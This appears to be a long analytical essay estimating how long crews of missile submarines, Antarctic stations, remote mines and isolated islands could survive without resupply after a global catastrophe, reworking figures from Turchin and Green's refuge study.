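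Problems build up even when a shipyard is available. HMS Vanguard's refit took almost seven years, according to Kefford. UK Defence Journal's *The crisis behind Britain's record-breaking submarine patrols* reports that it overran by four years and describes a shortage of nuclear-qualified engineers. After a catastrophe, a crew would have no dry dock and no engineers except those on board.

They could, however, accept faults that a navy would not. A refuge needs a sound hull, power, breathable air and a way to surface, but it doesn't have to be safe enough to carry nuclear weapons, quiet enough to avoid detection or ready to fire. Turchin and Green also point out that the submarine could sit still in deep water, or stay on the surface if conditions allowed, with much less wear than a boat that is always moving. Nobody has tried to keep a missile submarine going this way for years, so their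 five-year limit could be too high or too low.

### Illness and morale

Navies screen submariners for health before they sail, and most of the crew are fairly young. American missile submarines normally carry a specially trained medical corpsman rather than a doctor, because a helicopter or another ship can usually collect someone who becomes seriously ill. After a takeover, that help might not come. Appendicitis affects about one person in a thousand each year, so a crew of 155 could expect a case roughly every six and a half years. They would also have injuries, infections and bad teeth. The crew would have a good chance of getting through three months without a medical disaster, but over five years some of them would probably die of conditions that a hospital could treat. Losing one of the few people qualified to run the reactor could endanger everyone else.

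Morale is harder to estimate. British submariners work six hours on and six hours off for the whole patrol. Utley says some of them spend more than seven months moving within about 30 metres, and he expects some of the crew on the record patrol to develop serious mental health problems. Rob Forsyth, a former submarine commander who now campaigns against Trident, told The Sunday Post that his generation thought a crew could stay sane for three months at most. He expects six-month patrols to do lasting mental damage to some people. Kefford describes relationships ending and spouses filing for divorce while sailors were away, and UK Defence Journal reports that experienced people leave the service after very long patrols.

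The record shows that crews can still do their jobs after seven months, though many suffer for it. Turchin and Green knew of no case of mass psychosis on a missile submarine, which they credited to careful selection, good food, films and exercise equipment. But they were writing about crews who changed over roughly every three months and expected to go home.

Peacetime patrols can't show how a crew hiding from a catastrophe would cope. Most of the crew's relatives might be dead, and the crew wouldn't know when it was safe to come up. Turchin and Green warn of enormous stress and of conflicts that could threaten the boat. The danger might be greatest early on, when some of the crew would want to go home and search for their families, and the captain's authority would come from a government that might no longer exist.

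### The five-year calculation

To get five years of food into an Ohio, Turchin and Green start with its 24 Trident missiles, which weigh 59 tonnes each, or 1,416 tonnes in all, and replace them with the same weight of supplies. They allow each person 5 kilograms of supplies a day, which includes medicine, clothing and spare parts as well as food. A crew of 155 would use 775 kilograms a day, so the supplies would last

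1,416,000 ÷ 775 = 1,827 days,

or five years.

This works by weight, but the supplies also have to fit. A Trident II missile is about 13.4 metres long and 2.1 metres across, and its tube is about 2.2 metres wide inside. The tube has a volume of about 51 cubic metres over the length of the missile. Fitting 59 tonnes of supplies into that space would require a density of 1.16 tonnes per cubic metre, which is higher than that of water. Solid rocket fuel is that dense, but loose rice weighs only about 0.8 tonnes per cubic metre and boxed military rations about 0.4.

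Half a tonne per cubic metre is a reasonable guess for a mixture of food and other supplies. Boxes also fit badly into a round tube, and the crew need racks and some way to reach what is at the bottom, so perhaps a quarter of the space would go to waste. These are rough assumptions, but the answer falls a long way even without the wasted space:

| Assumption | Supplies | Days at 5 kg per person | Days at 2.5 kg per person |
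|---|---|---|---|
| 24 missiles replaced by equal weight | 1,416 tonnes | 1,827 | 3,654 |
| 24 tubes completely filled | 612 tonnes | 790 | 1,579 |
| 24 tubes, a quarter of the space wasted | 459 tonnes | 592 | 1,185 |
| 20 tubes, a quarter of the space wasted | 383 tonnes | 494 | 987 |

With all 24 tubes and some wasted space, the five-year figure falls to about 19 months. The last row is closer to a present-day Ohio. The U.S. Navy's *Fleet Ballistic Missile Submarines* (2025) says the navy deactivated four tubes on each boat to comply with the New START arms treaty, leaving room for 20 missiles. The treaty expired in February 2026, so it no longer prevents the navy from reactivating the tubes. The deactivated tubes could still hold food, but the last row counts only the other 20.

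The ration matters even more than the number of tubes. Turchin and Green say that each person might need only 2 or 3 kilograms of supplies a day. At 2.5 kilograms, the 20-tube figure rises back to 2.7 years. They also note that 600 grams of dry rice provides 2,100 calories. Even with a quarter of the space wasted, 24 tubes could hold enough rice to give each crew member that much a day for more than 20 years. The crew would also need protein, fat and vitamins, but a plain diet of rice, beans, oil and vitamin tablets could plausibly last for five years, by which time worn-out machinery might have forced them ashore.

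Turchin and Green's conclusion may still be right, even though their calculation is wrong. An Ohio-class submarine can't carry five years of supplies at the rate they chose, but it could carry five years of food for a crew willing to eat very simply.

### Why a crew could not do this at sea

The conversion requires advance warning, because dockside cranes lift the missiles out one at a time and somebody has to buy, pack and load several hundred tonnes of supplies. A crew already on patrol could not make the space by firing the missiles, because seawater would flood the empty tubes, and the food would still be ashore.

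Replacing the missiles with supplies also requires a dock with specialist engineers. A submerged submarine must weigh almost exactly as much as the water it displaces, and carrying 459 tonnes of supplies instead of 24 missiles would make the boat about 950 tonnes lighter. Workers would have to add ballast, some of which might take up room meant for food. As the crew ate the supplies, they would have to take on water to replace the lost weight.

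Most of all, the conversion needs a navy willing to give up the missiles, which the boat was built to carry. A government that feared a hostile AI might be even less willing to disarm than usual. Turchin and Green expected the conversion to use an old boat that was about to leave service. This would avoid the conflict, but the boat's machinery would be more worn.

A smaller change, storing supplies only in tubes that carry no missiles, would avoid most of this. The four deactivated tubes on an Ohio, if they are still empty, could hold about 77 tonnes under the same assumptions, enough to feed the crew for 99 days at 5 kilograms each a day, or more than six months at half that. British boats may have more room. Altman and Newdick report that they have 16 tubes but normally carry only eight missiles. Eight spare tubes could hold about 153 tonnes, enough to supply 140 people for about seven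 months at 5 kilograms each a day. Engineers would have to check the boat's balance and give the crew access to the food from inside, and some of the tubes may already hold equipment or ballast. Even so, this could at least double the endurance of an American crew on patrol, and a navy could do it during normal maintenance.

The full conversion would be less useful on a Columbia-class submarine, which will have only 16 missile tubes. With the same crew and assumptions, the tubes would hold 306 tonnes of supplies, enough for about 13 months at 5 kilograms per person a day. The reactor will last for the life of the boat, but an Ohio crew would never reach its fuel limit either.

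### When the food runs low

Food is the first limit on how long the crew of a present-day submarine could stay submerged. Even with strict rationing, an American crew at an average point in its patrol would need more food within about three and a half months, and some crews would have only a few weeks. A British crew at the start of a very long patrol might have enough for seven months or more. A serious breakdown or a collapse of discipline could force any crew to surface sooner.

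The crew couldn't safely stay at sea until their food ran out. Reaching land would be quick, since a boat travelling at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres a day and could cross most of an ocean in two weeks. But potatoes take three to four months to grow, and missile submarines don't normally carry seed. A crew who planned to live by farming would therefore need at least three months of food when they landed. The average American crew would have about that much, at half rations, on the day deliveries stopped, so they would have to head for land almost immediately, when the catastrophe might be at its worst.

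To stay submerged longer, the crew would need to find a place where food was already available. They could eat fish, seals and seabirds on some remote coasts if they had nets and knew how to use them. An abandoned port might still have tinned food in its warehouses, though going there would be dangerous. An inhabited island would have gardens and people who knew the local fishing grounds, but on Tristan da Cunha, a crew of 155 would increase the number of people to feed by about two-thirds.

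Getting ashore would be difficult too. An Ohio is 170 metres long and needs about 11 metres of water, far more than a small island harbour can offer, so the crew would have to anchor offshore and ferry people and supplies in small boats or rafts. Turchin and Green suggest that the submarine could then provide electricity and temporary shelter while the survivors established themselves. The reactor might have years of fuel left, but someone would have to stay on board to run it, and the submarine would no longer be hidden while it was anchored there.

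## How long Antarctic stations and remote mines could last

A missile submarine has power for years but food for only a few months. Antarctic stations and remote mines depend on deliveries of food and fuel. At the coldest sites, people without fuel would freeze before they starved.

With full fuel tanks, the American station at the South Pole could run normally for about a year, or for about four years if everyone immediately moved into one wing. McMurdo, on the coast, has far more fuel. After its annual supply ship visits, it probably has enough food to keep its winter staff alive for nearly three years. People deep in a mine might last only hours or days.

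### Fuel at the South Pole

The South Pole station gets all its electricity from diesel generators, which burn a jet fuel blended for extreme cold. Ski-equipped aircraft and tractor convoys bring the fuel from McMurdo in summer. According to The Antarctic Sun's *Fuels*, the tanks hold more than 450,000 US gallons (1.7 million litres), about one season's deliveries. NOAA, which runs an observatory there, reports 45 tanks under a long arch that snow has buried.

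How long a full set of tanks would last depends on whose figure for fuel use is right. The U.S. Antarctic Program, in a briefing based on the 2010–11 season, put the station's use at about 600,000 gallons a year, which would empty the tanks in nine months. But that figure covers the summer too, when the station housed 250 people and fuelled vehicles and visiting aircraft. The same briefing gives an electrical load of 650 kilowatts, which is a better guide to what a winter crew would burn. A large diesel generator produces about 3.5 kilowatt-hours from a litre of fuel, so F litres can supply a load of P kilowatts for

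3.5 F / P hours.

At 650 kilowatts, full tanks would last 9,170 hours, or about 12.6 months.

The date of the catastrophe would matter much less at the South Pole than on a submarine, where it determines how much food the crew has left. The South Pole gets no deliveries between mid-February and late October. If the crew there used fuel at the usual rate, fuel tanks that were full in mid-February would run dry early the following March, whether the outside world collapsed in April or in September. That is about the worst time to run out, because the sun sets in March and stays down for six months. Early news of the catastrophe would help the crew mainly by giving them more time to save fuel.

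*South Pole Electrical Infrastructure*, a brr.fyi blog post by an IT worker who spent the winter of 2023 at the South Pole, describes an emergency wing known as the Lifeboat, where the winter crew could retreat. It sits behind insulated fire doors and has its own generators, heating, water, kitchen and sleeping space. The whole crew could live in it, though not comfortably. Its two generators can produce 250 kilowatts each, and their waste heat can warm the wing.

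The table shows how long the fuel would last at different loads. The last column is for a crew who live normally all winter and start saving fuel only when the first aircraft fails to arrive at the end of October.

| Electrical load | Fuel per year | Full tanks in mid-February | Fuel left at the end of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 kW, normal running | 1.63 million litres | 12.6 months | 4 months |
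| 250 kW, one Lifeboat generator at full power | 630,000 litres | 2.7 years | 11 months |
| 170 kW | 430,000 litres | 4 years | 16 months |
| 100 kW | 250,000 litres | 6.8 years | 2.2 years |

These figures assume that the generators' waste heat is enough to keep the wing warm. If the crew also had to run boilers, the fuel would run out sooner. At 170 kilowatts, a crew that began saving fuel in February could get through four winters, while one that waited until October would get through only one more.

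Food at the South Pole is harder to estimate. The crew must have at least eight and a half months' supply when the last aircraft leaves, and presumably keeps a reserve, but the American documents do not give a quantity. The U.S. Antarctic Program Blue Ribbon Panel's *More and Better Science in Antarctica Through Increased Logistical Effectiveness* (2012), a review for the White House and the National Science Foundation, found that all the American stations run out of some foods before a season ends.

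Extra food would be easy to supply. A person can live on about 0.8 kilograms a day of dry food such as rice, beans, milk powder and oil, so forty people would need 11.7 tonnes a year. One of the ski-equipped aircraft can carry that in a single flight, since its capacity is 11.8 tonnes, and the food would keep almost indefinitely in the cold. A year's fuel at 170 kilowatts weighs about 340 tonnes and would take 29 flights. According to brr.fyi, the aircraft burn 1.33 kilograms of fuel for each kilogram they deliver, and the tractor convoys burn 0.56.

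### When the generators stop

The South Pole station has three main generators of 750 kilowatts each. One runs, one stands ready, and mechanics can work on the third. If all three fail, the crew can start the Lifeboat's generators from batteries. They also keep emergency fuel in tanks around the site in case they lose the main store.

The fuel freezes at about −58°C, and the midwinter air is often colder than that, so fuel in the surface tanks could freeze. The main tanks are safer because they are in a buried arch that stays between about −43°C and −51°C all year.

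If every generator stopped, the crew would lose heat and water along with electricity. Waste heat from the generators warms the main building and melts ice to maintain a pool deep below the surface, which supplies the station's drinking water. Without that heat, the pipes would soon begin to freeze, and eventually the pool would too. The average temperature outside is about −49°C, according to NSF's *Amundsen-Scott South Pole Station*, and winter temperatures can drop below −80°C.

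Raytheon Polar Services, the station's contractor, planned in detail for a partial power failure. Its *South Pole Station Emergency Energy Conservation* (2002) covers an earlier layout of the station, when backup power was about half the normal supply. If demand stayed above 474 kilowatts for five minutes, a breaker would open and black out the station. To prevent this, staff would cut power to the laundry first, then the greenhouse, then recreation areas, workshops, summer housing and science buildings. They would keep communications, the medical room, the fuel pumps and the power plants running for as long as they could.

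The crew of Vostok, a Soviet station on the high inland plateau, once had to cope with much less. In April 1982, at the start of winter, a fire killed a mechanic and destroyed the main and backup generators. The other 20 men crowded into one building, heated it with diesel stoves made from gas cylinders, and got a small old generator working. They survived for about seven months until relief came.

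Fuel burned in stoves would also last a long time, because a litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat. If 50 kilowatts kept one well-insulated building habitable, the South Pole's full tanks would last 39 years. The crew would run out of food long before fuel, but they would be cold, dirty and at constant risk of fire and carbon monoxide poisoning.

Wind and solar power could also save fuel. Babinec, Baring-Gould and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility of renewable energy for power generation at the South Pole*, modelled a system with solar panels, wind turbines, lithium-ion batteries and diesel backup. For a steady load of 170 kilowatts, it cut diesel use by 95 per cent and paid for itself in about two years. With that saving, the four years in the table would in theory become 80, but the batteries and turbines would wear out long before then.

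The saving depends on wind, because the solar panels produce nothing during the six months of darkness. The turbine that Babinec and colleagues chose shuts down below −40°C, which is warmer than the average temperature at the Pole. They assumed that engineers could make it work down to −70°C and that its 30-metre tower could stand on ice. Nobody has yet put up a turbine tower of that size and weight there, and a crew in trouble could not build the system themselves.

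In summer, the crew could also leave. The convoy route to McMurdo is about 1,660 kilometres long, and in 2010–11 the tractors took 19 days to drive back along it. Those tractors spend the winter at McMurdo, so the crew would have to use the station's own vehicles, some of which might break down on the way. Even so, driving to the coast in November might be safer than spending a second winter at the Pole on short supplies.

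### McMurdo's larger stores

McMurdo can store about 13 million gallons (49 million litres) of fuel, according to The Antarctic Sun's *Fuels Department puts pedal to the metal at end of season* (2013). That would run the entire American programme for two years. This reserve is the nearest thing in Antarctica to planning for a catastrophe, but the National Science Foundation wanted it only in case sea ice or some other problem prevented one summer's delivery.

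The two-year figure includes fuel for continued flights by aircraft, which use the most. If they stopped flying, McMurdo would need much less fuel. Generating its electrical load of about 1.7 megawatts takes 4.3 million litres a year. If boilers and vehicles together used the same amount again, full tanks would last 5.8 years and half-full tanks 2.9 years.

The staff could extend this much further by abandoning most of the station. McMurdo has more than 100 buildings, and the U.S. Antarctic Program Blue Ribbon Panel reported that the 14 worst-insulated ones used half the heating fuel. If 180 people moved into one or two good buildings and used a million litres a year, even half-full tanks would last about 25 years. The fuel might deteriorate before then, and the engines would need parts.

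McMurdo also has some power that doesn't depend on deliveries. Three wind turbines, which it shares with New Zealand's neighbouring Scott Base, supply 20 to 30 per cent of its electricity. When the wind blew, that would be more than enough for a small group in one building. But a storm in May 2012 disabled three of the four turbines at McMurdo's satellite communications site, and nobody could repair them until summer. McMurdo also had a nuclear reactor from 1962 to 1972, but its operators retired it early because of construction flaws and had to clean up the contamination.

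Food would probably run out first. The main supply ship arrives around the end of summer with goods for the year. The 2026 ship carried 372 pieces of cargo (Cannon, 2026, *MSC Chartered Ship Arrives at McMurdo Station*). Most of the people who eat this food come the following summer, so anyone stranded over the winter would have a large reserve.

In 2010–11, about 180 people wintered at McMurdo for 31 weeks and about 1,050 lived there for the 21 weeks of summer. They needed food for

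(180 × 217) + (1,050 × 147) = about 193,000 person-days.

This food would last the 180 winterers 1,074 days, or 2.9 years, if the ship delivered all of it in February and no summer staff ever arrived. The actual figure may be lower because aircraft bring some of the food during the year, but rationing could make the food last longer.

A catastrophe just before the ship arrived would be much worse, because more than a thousand people might be at McMurdo with only what was left of the previous year's food. The aircraft could still fly some of them out if there were somewhere safe to go.

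### Growing food indoors

The best evidence on Antarctic farming comes from Neumayer III, a German station on the coastal ice shelf. In 2018 the German Aerospace Center ran a container greenhouse there, called EDEN ISS, to test ways of growing food in space. The plants grew under electric lights with their roots hanging in the air, and nozzles sprayed the roots with nutrients. In nine and a half months, 12.5 square metres of growing space produced 268 kilograms of food, mostly lettuce, cucumbers and tomatoes.

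The greenhouse was a great success as a source of fresh vegetables, but it provided very few calories. At about 170 calories per kilogram, the harvest contained about 46,000. The ten people who wintered at the station would have needed about 7.1 million over the same period, so the greenhouse supplied 0.6 per cent of their calories, less than two days' food for the group. The vitamins and the pleasure of eating fresh food would be worth more to an isolated crew than the calories.

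Potatoes, wheat and soya would do much better. Researchers who study food for space missions usually estimate that 40 to 50 square metres of such crops under bright lights could feed one person. EDEN ISS used an average of about 0.8 kilowatts per square metre, so 50 square metres would take 40 kilowatts. Feeding 40 people at the South Pole would take 1,600 kilowatts, more than two of the main generators can produce together. The greenhouse would empty the station's full fuel tanks in about five months.

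Diesel-powered farming makes no sense in an emergency, and Raytheon was right to cut off the greenhouse early. Farming would need another source of power. In *Mountains of Madness*, Long (2001), a palaeontologist who worked in Antarctica, imagines large cities on the polar plateau with wind and solar power and vast indoor farms. He presents them as a last resort for the distant future, if people ruined the rest of the planet. The crew of an existing station would have neither the equipment to do this nor the industry to make it.

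### Living on seals and penguins

Nothing edible lives at the South Pole, but people on the coast could hunt. Explorers there have survived on seals and penguins several times when their ships failed to return.

In January 1912 a ship landed the Northern Party, six men from Robert Falcon Scott's last expedition, on the coast of Victoria Land with food for several weeks. Sea ice stopped the ship from collecting them. They dug a cave in a snowdrift and lived in it for about seven months, eating seal and penguin and burning blubber for heat and light. They had frostbite and severe diarrhoea, and soot covered everything they owned. In the spring all six walked more than 300 kilometres to the expedition's base.

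Four years later, 22 of Ernest Shackleton's men spent four and a half months on Elephant Island, off the Antarctic Peninsula, living under two upturned boats. They too ate seals and penguins, but by August the animals had become scarce, and the men were boiling old bones and collecting limpets and seaweed. They all survived, though one had lost the toes of one foot to frostbite.

The longest of these cases took place close to where McMurdo now stands. In May 1915 a gale carried away the ship of another Shackleton party and stranded ten men on Ross Island for 20 months, until January 1917. They had huts and some stores from earlier expeditions, but relied heavily on seals. Seven of the men survived. One died of scurvy on a long sledging journey, and two disappeared while crossing unsafe sea ice.

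These cases show that small groups can live this way for at least one winter, and perhaps two with a hut. They are weaker evidence that people could last longer, because the men were used to hardship and most had some reason to expect a ship or a better-stocked base eventually.

Whether a station could live by hunting would also depend on the size of its crew. An adult Weddell seal might provide 100 kilograms of meat and, after people had burned most of its blubber, 40 kilograms of edible fat, or about 440,000 calories in total. Ten people eating 3,000 calories a day would need 25 seals a year, and McMurdo's 180 winterers would need about 450. The seals that breed near McMurdo produce very roughly 500 pups a year, so a full winter crew could ruin the local population within a few years. A group the size of Neumayer's would have a much better chance, and emperor penguins breed near that station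 during the winter.

The crew would need to kill most of a year's food in summer and let it freeze, because most seals spend the winter under the sea ice, where people can't easily reach them, and Adélie penguins go to sea. Long suggests that people could one day farm seals, penguins and whales, and he puts the krill around Antarctica at 5,000 million tonnes. Later estimates are closer to 400 million, which is still an enormous amount of food. But krill live in open water, and a station has no trawler. Long also warns that krill contain too much fluoride to eat safely without processing.

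The Antarctic Treaty's environmental protocol, in force since 1998, limits how far a station can prepare to support itself. Nobody may kill native mammals or birds without a permit. The protocol also restricts imports of plants, animals and non-sterile soil, and it required countries to remove their sled dogs by 1994. Stations can grow vegetables indoors with a permit, but they can't keep chickens or plant an outdoor garden.

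The treaty's ban on killing animals has an exception for emergencies that threaten human life, so starving people could hunt legally. The ban mainly affects whether they would have the skills and equipment to do so. Most people at a modern station have never hunted there and may have no suitable weapons, whereas the explorers of 1912 had killed and butchered seals before they needed to live on them.

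### Disease, injury and quarrels

A station closed for the winter is very well protected from an epidemic elsewhere, but the last people to arrive before it closes can bring the disease in. Covid-19 first reached Antarctica in December 2020, when 36 people at Chile's Bernardo O'Higgins base caught it after contact with a supply ship. A year later it infected about two-thirds of the 25 people at Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station, although all of them had been vaccinated, tested and quarantined. At McMurdo, around a tenth of the population had it in November 2022.

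Each of these outbreaks began while people were coming and going. But a virus can also linger in a small group. In 1969, colds broke out at a British base on Adelaide Island after its 12 men had been completely isolated for 17 weeks. The source was never clear, but the case suggests that a few months without illness do not prove a station is free of infection.

As on a submarine, serious illness would be more dangerous than usual, because the clinics at American stations rely on flying severe cases out. This happens even in midwinter. Bernama (2026) reported that an Australian aircraft landed at McMurdo in darkness on 31 July 2026, in temperatures as low as −43°C, and took a patient to hospital in New Zealand. The first attempt had failed because of the weather.

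Members of small groups can also turn on each other. In March 2025 a member of the nine-person winter team at SANAE IV, a South African station about 170 kilometres inland, wrote an email accusing a colleague of assaulting one team member and threatening to kill them, and said that people feared for their safety. South Africa's environment minister said the trouble started with a dispute over a change to the work schedule. The team had passed psychological tests before leaving, and were not due home until about December. The minister's department spoke to the team regularly from South Africa, and said that the accused man had apologised and the station was calm.

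The dispute shows how quickly a minor disagreement can become dangerous when nobody can leave, and how much a station depends on outsiders to settle such disputes. After a catastrophe, the crew would have no minister to call or relief ship to look forward to.

People in danger sometimes stay united. The Vostok crew worked together after the fire, and the Northern Party lived peacefully in their cave. Their leader, Victor Campbell, drew a line across the floor between the officers and the seamen, and told each side to act as if it could not hear the other. These were naval men who accepted his authority, but a station of scientists, cooks and mechanics might need a different arrangement.

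### Deep underground mines

A deep mine provides people with little besides the rock overhead. Its miners depend on fans and cooling, pumps to remove water, and electric hoists to get out.

Refuges in American coal mines are designed for short stays. They are meant to keep miners alive after a fire or explosion until rescuers reach them. The rules normally require breathable air for 96 hours, along with food and water, but allow 48 hours of air if the company has arranged to drill a hole and send in more supplies.

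Carbon dioxide would be the first problem in a sealed room, as on a submarine. Each person exhales about 0.54 cubic metres a day. With 10 cubic metres of air per person and nothing to absorb the gas, it would reach 3 per cent in about 13 hours, enough to cause headaches and heavy breathing. The time increases in proportion to the space per person. A tunnel two kilometres long and four metres wide and high would give 33 people almost 1,000 cubic metres each, and carbon dioxide would take nearly two months to reach 3 per cent.

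A collapse on 5 August 2010 trapped 33 miners about 700 metres down in the San José mine near Copiapó in Chile. They survived partly because they had some two kilometres of tunnel to move around in. Their shelter held enough food for about ten men for two days. They made it last by eating a couple of spoonfuls of tuna, a little milk and a biscuit every 48 hours, and drank water stored for the machinery. On the 17th day a drill broke through, and rescuers began sending food, water and medicine down narrow holes.

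The men came out after 69 days, but they lived on supplies from the surface for the last 52. They survived unaided for only the first 17 days, and by then they had almost nothing left to eat. A better-stocked shelter in the same tunnels might have kept them alive for months, because the air stayed breathable and the humid heat was bearable.

The rock at the bottom of South Africa's deepest gold mines, four kilometres down, is hotter than 60°C, so people could not live there without cooling. Turchin and Green think bunkers even three kilometres down might be possible only in ice, or in rock close to ice.

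In February 2018 a storm cut power to the Beatrix gold mine in South Africa, stopping the hoists and trapping 955 people underground for more than a day. Everyone got out after engineers restored the supply. If the power had failed permanently, the miners would have faced a very long climb through rising heat, and water would have begun to fill the lowest workings. Flooding might take days or many months, depending on the mine.

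A deep mine could serve as a refuge only if someone had stocked a shallower level and installed a separate air and power supply there. That would amount to building a bunker in an old tunnel, and no working mine has been equipped this way on the scale needed.

### Fly-in mines with a season's fuel

Remote surface mines in the far north are much more like polar stations. Several diamond mines in Canada's Northwest Territories receive nearly all their diesel over an ice road that runs mostly across frozen lakes. The road opens around the start of February and stays open for only about two months, so each mine's tanks have to hold enough diesel for the other ten.

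One of these mines, Diavik, is on an island in a lake about 300 kilometres north-east of Yellowknife. It began producing diamonds in 2003, and its owner, Rio Tinto, planned to end production in 2026. Its four large wind turbines have supplied around a tenth of its electricity since 2012. Like any mine, it would be useful as a refuge only while a company had a reason to keep the camp heated and the fuel tanks full.

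Most of the fuel at such a mine goes to trucks, drills and processing machinery. If production stopped, the camp might need only a tenth of the usual amount. That share is an assumption, but it shows how much the date of a catastrophe would matter:

| When deliveries stop | Fuel left at normal use | Fuel left for the camp alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the ice road closes | 10 months | 8.3 years |
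| Halfway to the next season | 5 months | 4.2 years |
| Just before the road reopens, with a month in reserve | 1 month | 10 months |

Mines keep some reserve, but it may be small. In 2006 a warm winter closed the ice road early, and the companies had to fly in fuel at great expense.

Food would run out much sooner. Aircraft bring supplies all year, so a mine has less reason than the South Pole station to store eight months of meals. Even on a plain diet, a camp of 500 people would need 12 tonnes of dry food a month. Some workers know how to hunt and fish, but the region's main caribou herd has fallen from several hundred thousand animals in the 1980s to fewer than 10,000, and the lakes probably don't have enough fish to feed a whole camp for many years.

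The workers would also have a strong reason to leave, since their families are elsewhere. Unlike people wintering at the South Pole, they could drive out over the ice in the right season, using the mine's own trucks. A small group that stayed behind would have far more food and fuel per person, and might last for years on supplies that would last 500 people only weeks.

Mines with roads open all year, including many in Australia, have less need for large fuel tanks and probably keep weeks of diesel rather than months. Mines in Australia's dry interior could also run short of water if pumps or pipelines failed.

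A coal mine can in principle supply its own fuel. In their study of islands, Turchin and Green list coal as an energy source on Spitsbergen, in the Norwegian Arctic, and recommend its old mines for very long-term storage. Many of these mines run through frozen ground, so they need no cooling and stay mostly dry. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which stores duplicate crop seeds, uses the same cold rock.

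But Longyearbyen, the main Norwegian town there, switched its power station from coal to imported diesel in 2023, and Norway closed its last mine on the archipelago in 2025. The Russian settlement of Barentsburg, with a few hundred people, has continued to mine coal and burn it for heat and electricity. Its residents could stay warm as long as they kept the mine and power station working, but most of their food comes by ship.

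## How long isolated islands could last

Remote islands are the only one of these refuges with communities that already grow much of their own food. People on some small islands have fed themselves for centuries without regular deliveries, and those on Tikopia, in the Solomon Islands, have done so for about 3,000 years. But most remote islanders now buy flour, diesel and medicine that come by ship. If the ships stopped, they would have to return to an older way of life that they know less well than their grandparents did.

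### What people need from an island

A small community needs surprisingly little farmland. A hectare of potatoes yielding 15 tonnes contains about 11.6 million calories, enough to feed nearly 14 people for a year at 2,300 calories a day. Without bought fertiliser the yield might halve, and the growers would have to keep about a tenth of the crop for seed and might lose a fifth to rot. One hectare would then feed

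(7,500 kg × 0.7 × 770 calories per kg) ÷ (2,300 calories × 365 days) = 4.8 people.

A village of 200 would need about 42 hectares of land, less than half a square kilometre. This estimate rests on rough assumptions. A single outbreak of blight could destroy the crop, so the village would also need animals, fish or a second staple.

An island's supply of fresh water depends on its shape. Mountains catch rain and feed streams, while people on low coral islands rely on rain tanks and a thin layer of groundwater that seawater can contaminate. Islanders also need fuel for cooking and, in cold places, for heating. Boats let them fish beyond the shore and leave if they have to, but someone must know how to build them and find the timber, rope and sailcloth.

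Turchin and Green add that the ideal island is thousands of kilometres from large settlements, has 100 to 1,000 people, and has a mountain at least a kilometre high where people could escape a tsunami. It also has no active volcano, a harbour that can take large ships, and laws that allow building. Some of these conditions conflict. A harbour that suits a friendly submarine also suits an attacker, and many of the most remote islands are nature reserves, where the law may not allow building.

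Turchin and Green mark 11 of the 15 islands they compare as self-sustaining. These include Guam, which imports nearly all its food, and Japan, which produces less than two-fifths of the calories its people eat. The label can only mean that an island has enough resources for some people to live on, not that all its present residents could manage without imports.

### Kerguelen without its sheep

Turchin and Green's main example is Kerguelen, which they mark as self-sustaining. The main island covers about 7,000 square kilometres and has deep fjords, an ice cap that could supply water, and perhaps some heat left in an old volcano. They also mention edible plants and many edible animals, including 3,000 sheep.

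Only about 150 sheep were left on Kerguelen in March 2014, all of them male, according to *Kerguelen's alien herbivorous mammals are on the way out*, a news item from ACAP, an international agreement that protects albatrosses and petrels. The French authorities had decided to eradicate the flock, according to AgroParisTech, a French agricultural university. Since sheep rarely live much beyond 12 years, the last of them have probably died. Reindeer still live on the main island, but France's biodiversity agency, OFB (2026), describes a project to continue controlling them.

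These campaigns help native plants and seabirds but remove food that survivors might need. Kerguelen is a national nature reserve, so it fits poorly with Turchin and Green's own condition that the law should allow development.

The 45 or so staff on Kerguelen could still find plenty to eat. The island has rabbits, seals, penguins, mussels and a wild cabbage that sailors once ate to prevent scurvy. In 1825 a shipwreck stranded the English sealer John Nunn and three companions there, and they lived by hunting for about two years until another ship found them. But disease could make this food less reliable. *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), published by the islands' administration, TAAF, reports an animal epidemic on Kerguelen and neighbouring Crozet in 2025. On Macquarie Island, which Turchin and Green consider similar to Kerguelen, Australia prepared to evacuate its whole research station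 for fear of bird flu, according to The Maritime Executive's *Icebreaker to Extract Macquarie Island Researchers Due to Bird Flu Fear*.

Keeping warm would be harder. The average temperature is about 7°C in summer and 2°C in winter, according to the French Polar Institute, and there are no large trees to burn. TAAF's *Plan de gestion de la réserve naturelle nationale des Terres australes françaises* (2019) lists 673,000 litres of diesel used by the station's generators in 2014 and another 155,000 by its boilers. All of it came on the supply ship, which makes four voyages a year.

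If the tanks held six months of fuel at that rate, they could run the boilers alone for about 2.7 years. The six months is an assumption, but the comparison shows how much longer the fuel would last if the staff shut down the laboratories and satellite equipment. Turchin and Green point out that islands have plenty of wind, and Kerguelen has some of the strongest in the world. But every attempt to use wind power there had failed by the time of TAAF's plan, in which TAAF blames the isolation, the violent weather, the birds and the frequent changes of staff.

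French settlers raised sheep at Port-Couvreux on Kerguelen from 1913 to 1931, according to *Impact of a past sheep farming activity (1913-1931) on the vegetation* by Frenot, Gloaguen and colleagues. The venture failed, and a ship had to take the last inhabitants away. Discover France reports that they left a cemetery with five anonymous graves.

Turchin and Green warn that people could be trapped on Kerguelen forever because they would have no timber for ships. They suggest storing tree seeds there, along with windbreaks and fertiliser. A tree planted after the catastrophe would take decades to grow big enough for a boat.

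A small group that learned to hunt could probably survive on Kerguelen for several years, and perhaps much longer. But nobody has lived there permanently without outside supplies, and the island offers less food now than when Turchin and Green recommended it.

### Tristan da Cunha and Pitcairn

Tristan da Cunha isn't among Turchin and Green's 15 islands, although it meets more of their conditions than Kerguelen does. It had 216 residents in May 2026, according to Devdiscourse's *What to know about Tristan da Cunha* (2026).

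They had about 1,000 acres (400 hectares) of poor grazing, 300 cattle and 500 sheep when the island advertised for a farming adviser, according to The Cattle Site's *Remote Atlantic Island Looks for Agricultural Advisor* (2016). The main crop was potatoes, and the adviser's job included reducing the need for imported food. By the calculation above, 45 hectares of potatoes would feed everyone. That is about a ninth of the grazing land, though some of that land is probably unsuitable for digging.

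Conrad Glass, Tristan da Cunha's chief constable, told National Geographic that Tristanians think of potatoes as insurance in case money loses its value. They use fertiliser pellets, but also spread crushed lobster shells and sheep's wool on the plots so that they could still fertilise them without pellets. An islander writing for Isle of Man Today said that Tristan is mostly self-sufficient, but that its people couldn't survive completely without outside help "unless we absolutely have to".

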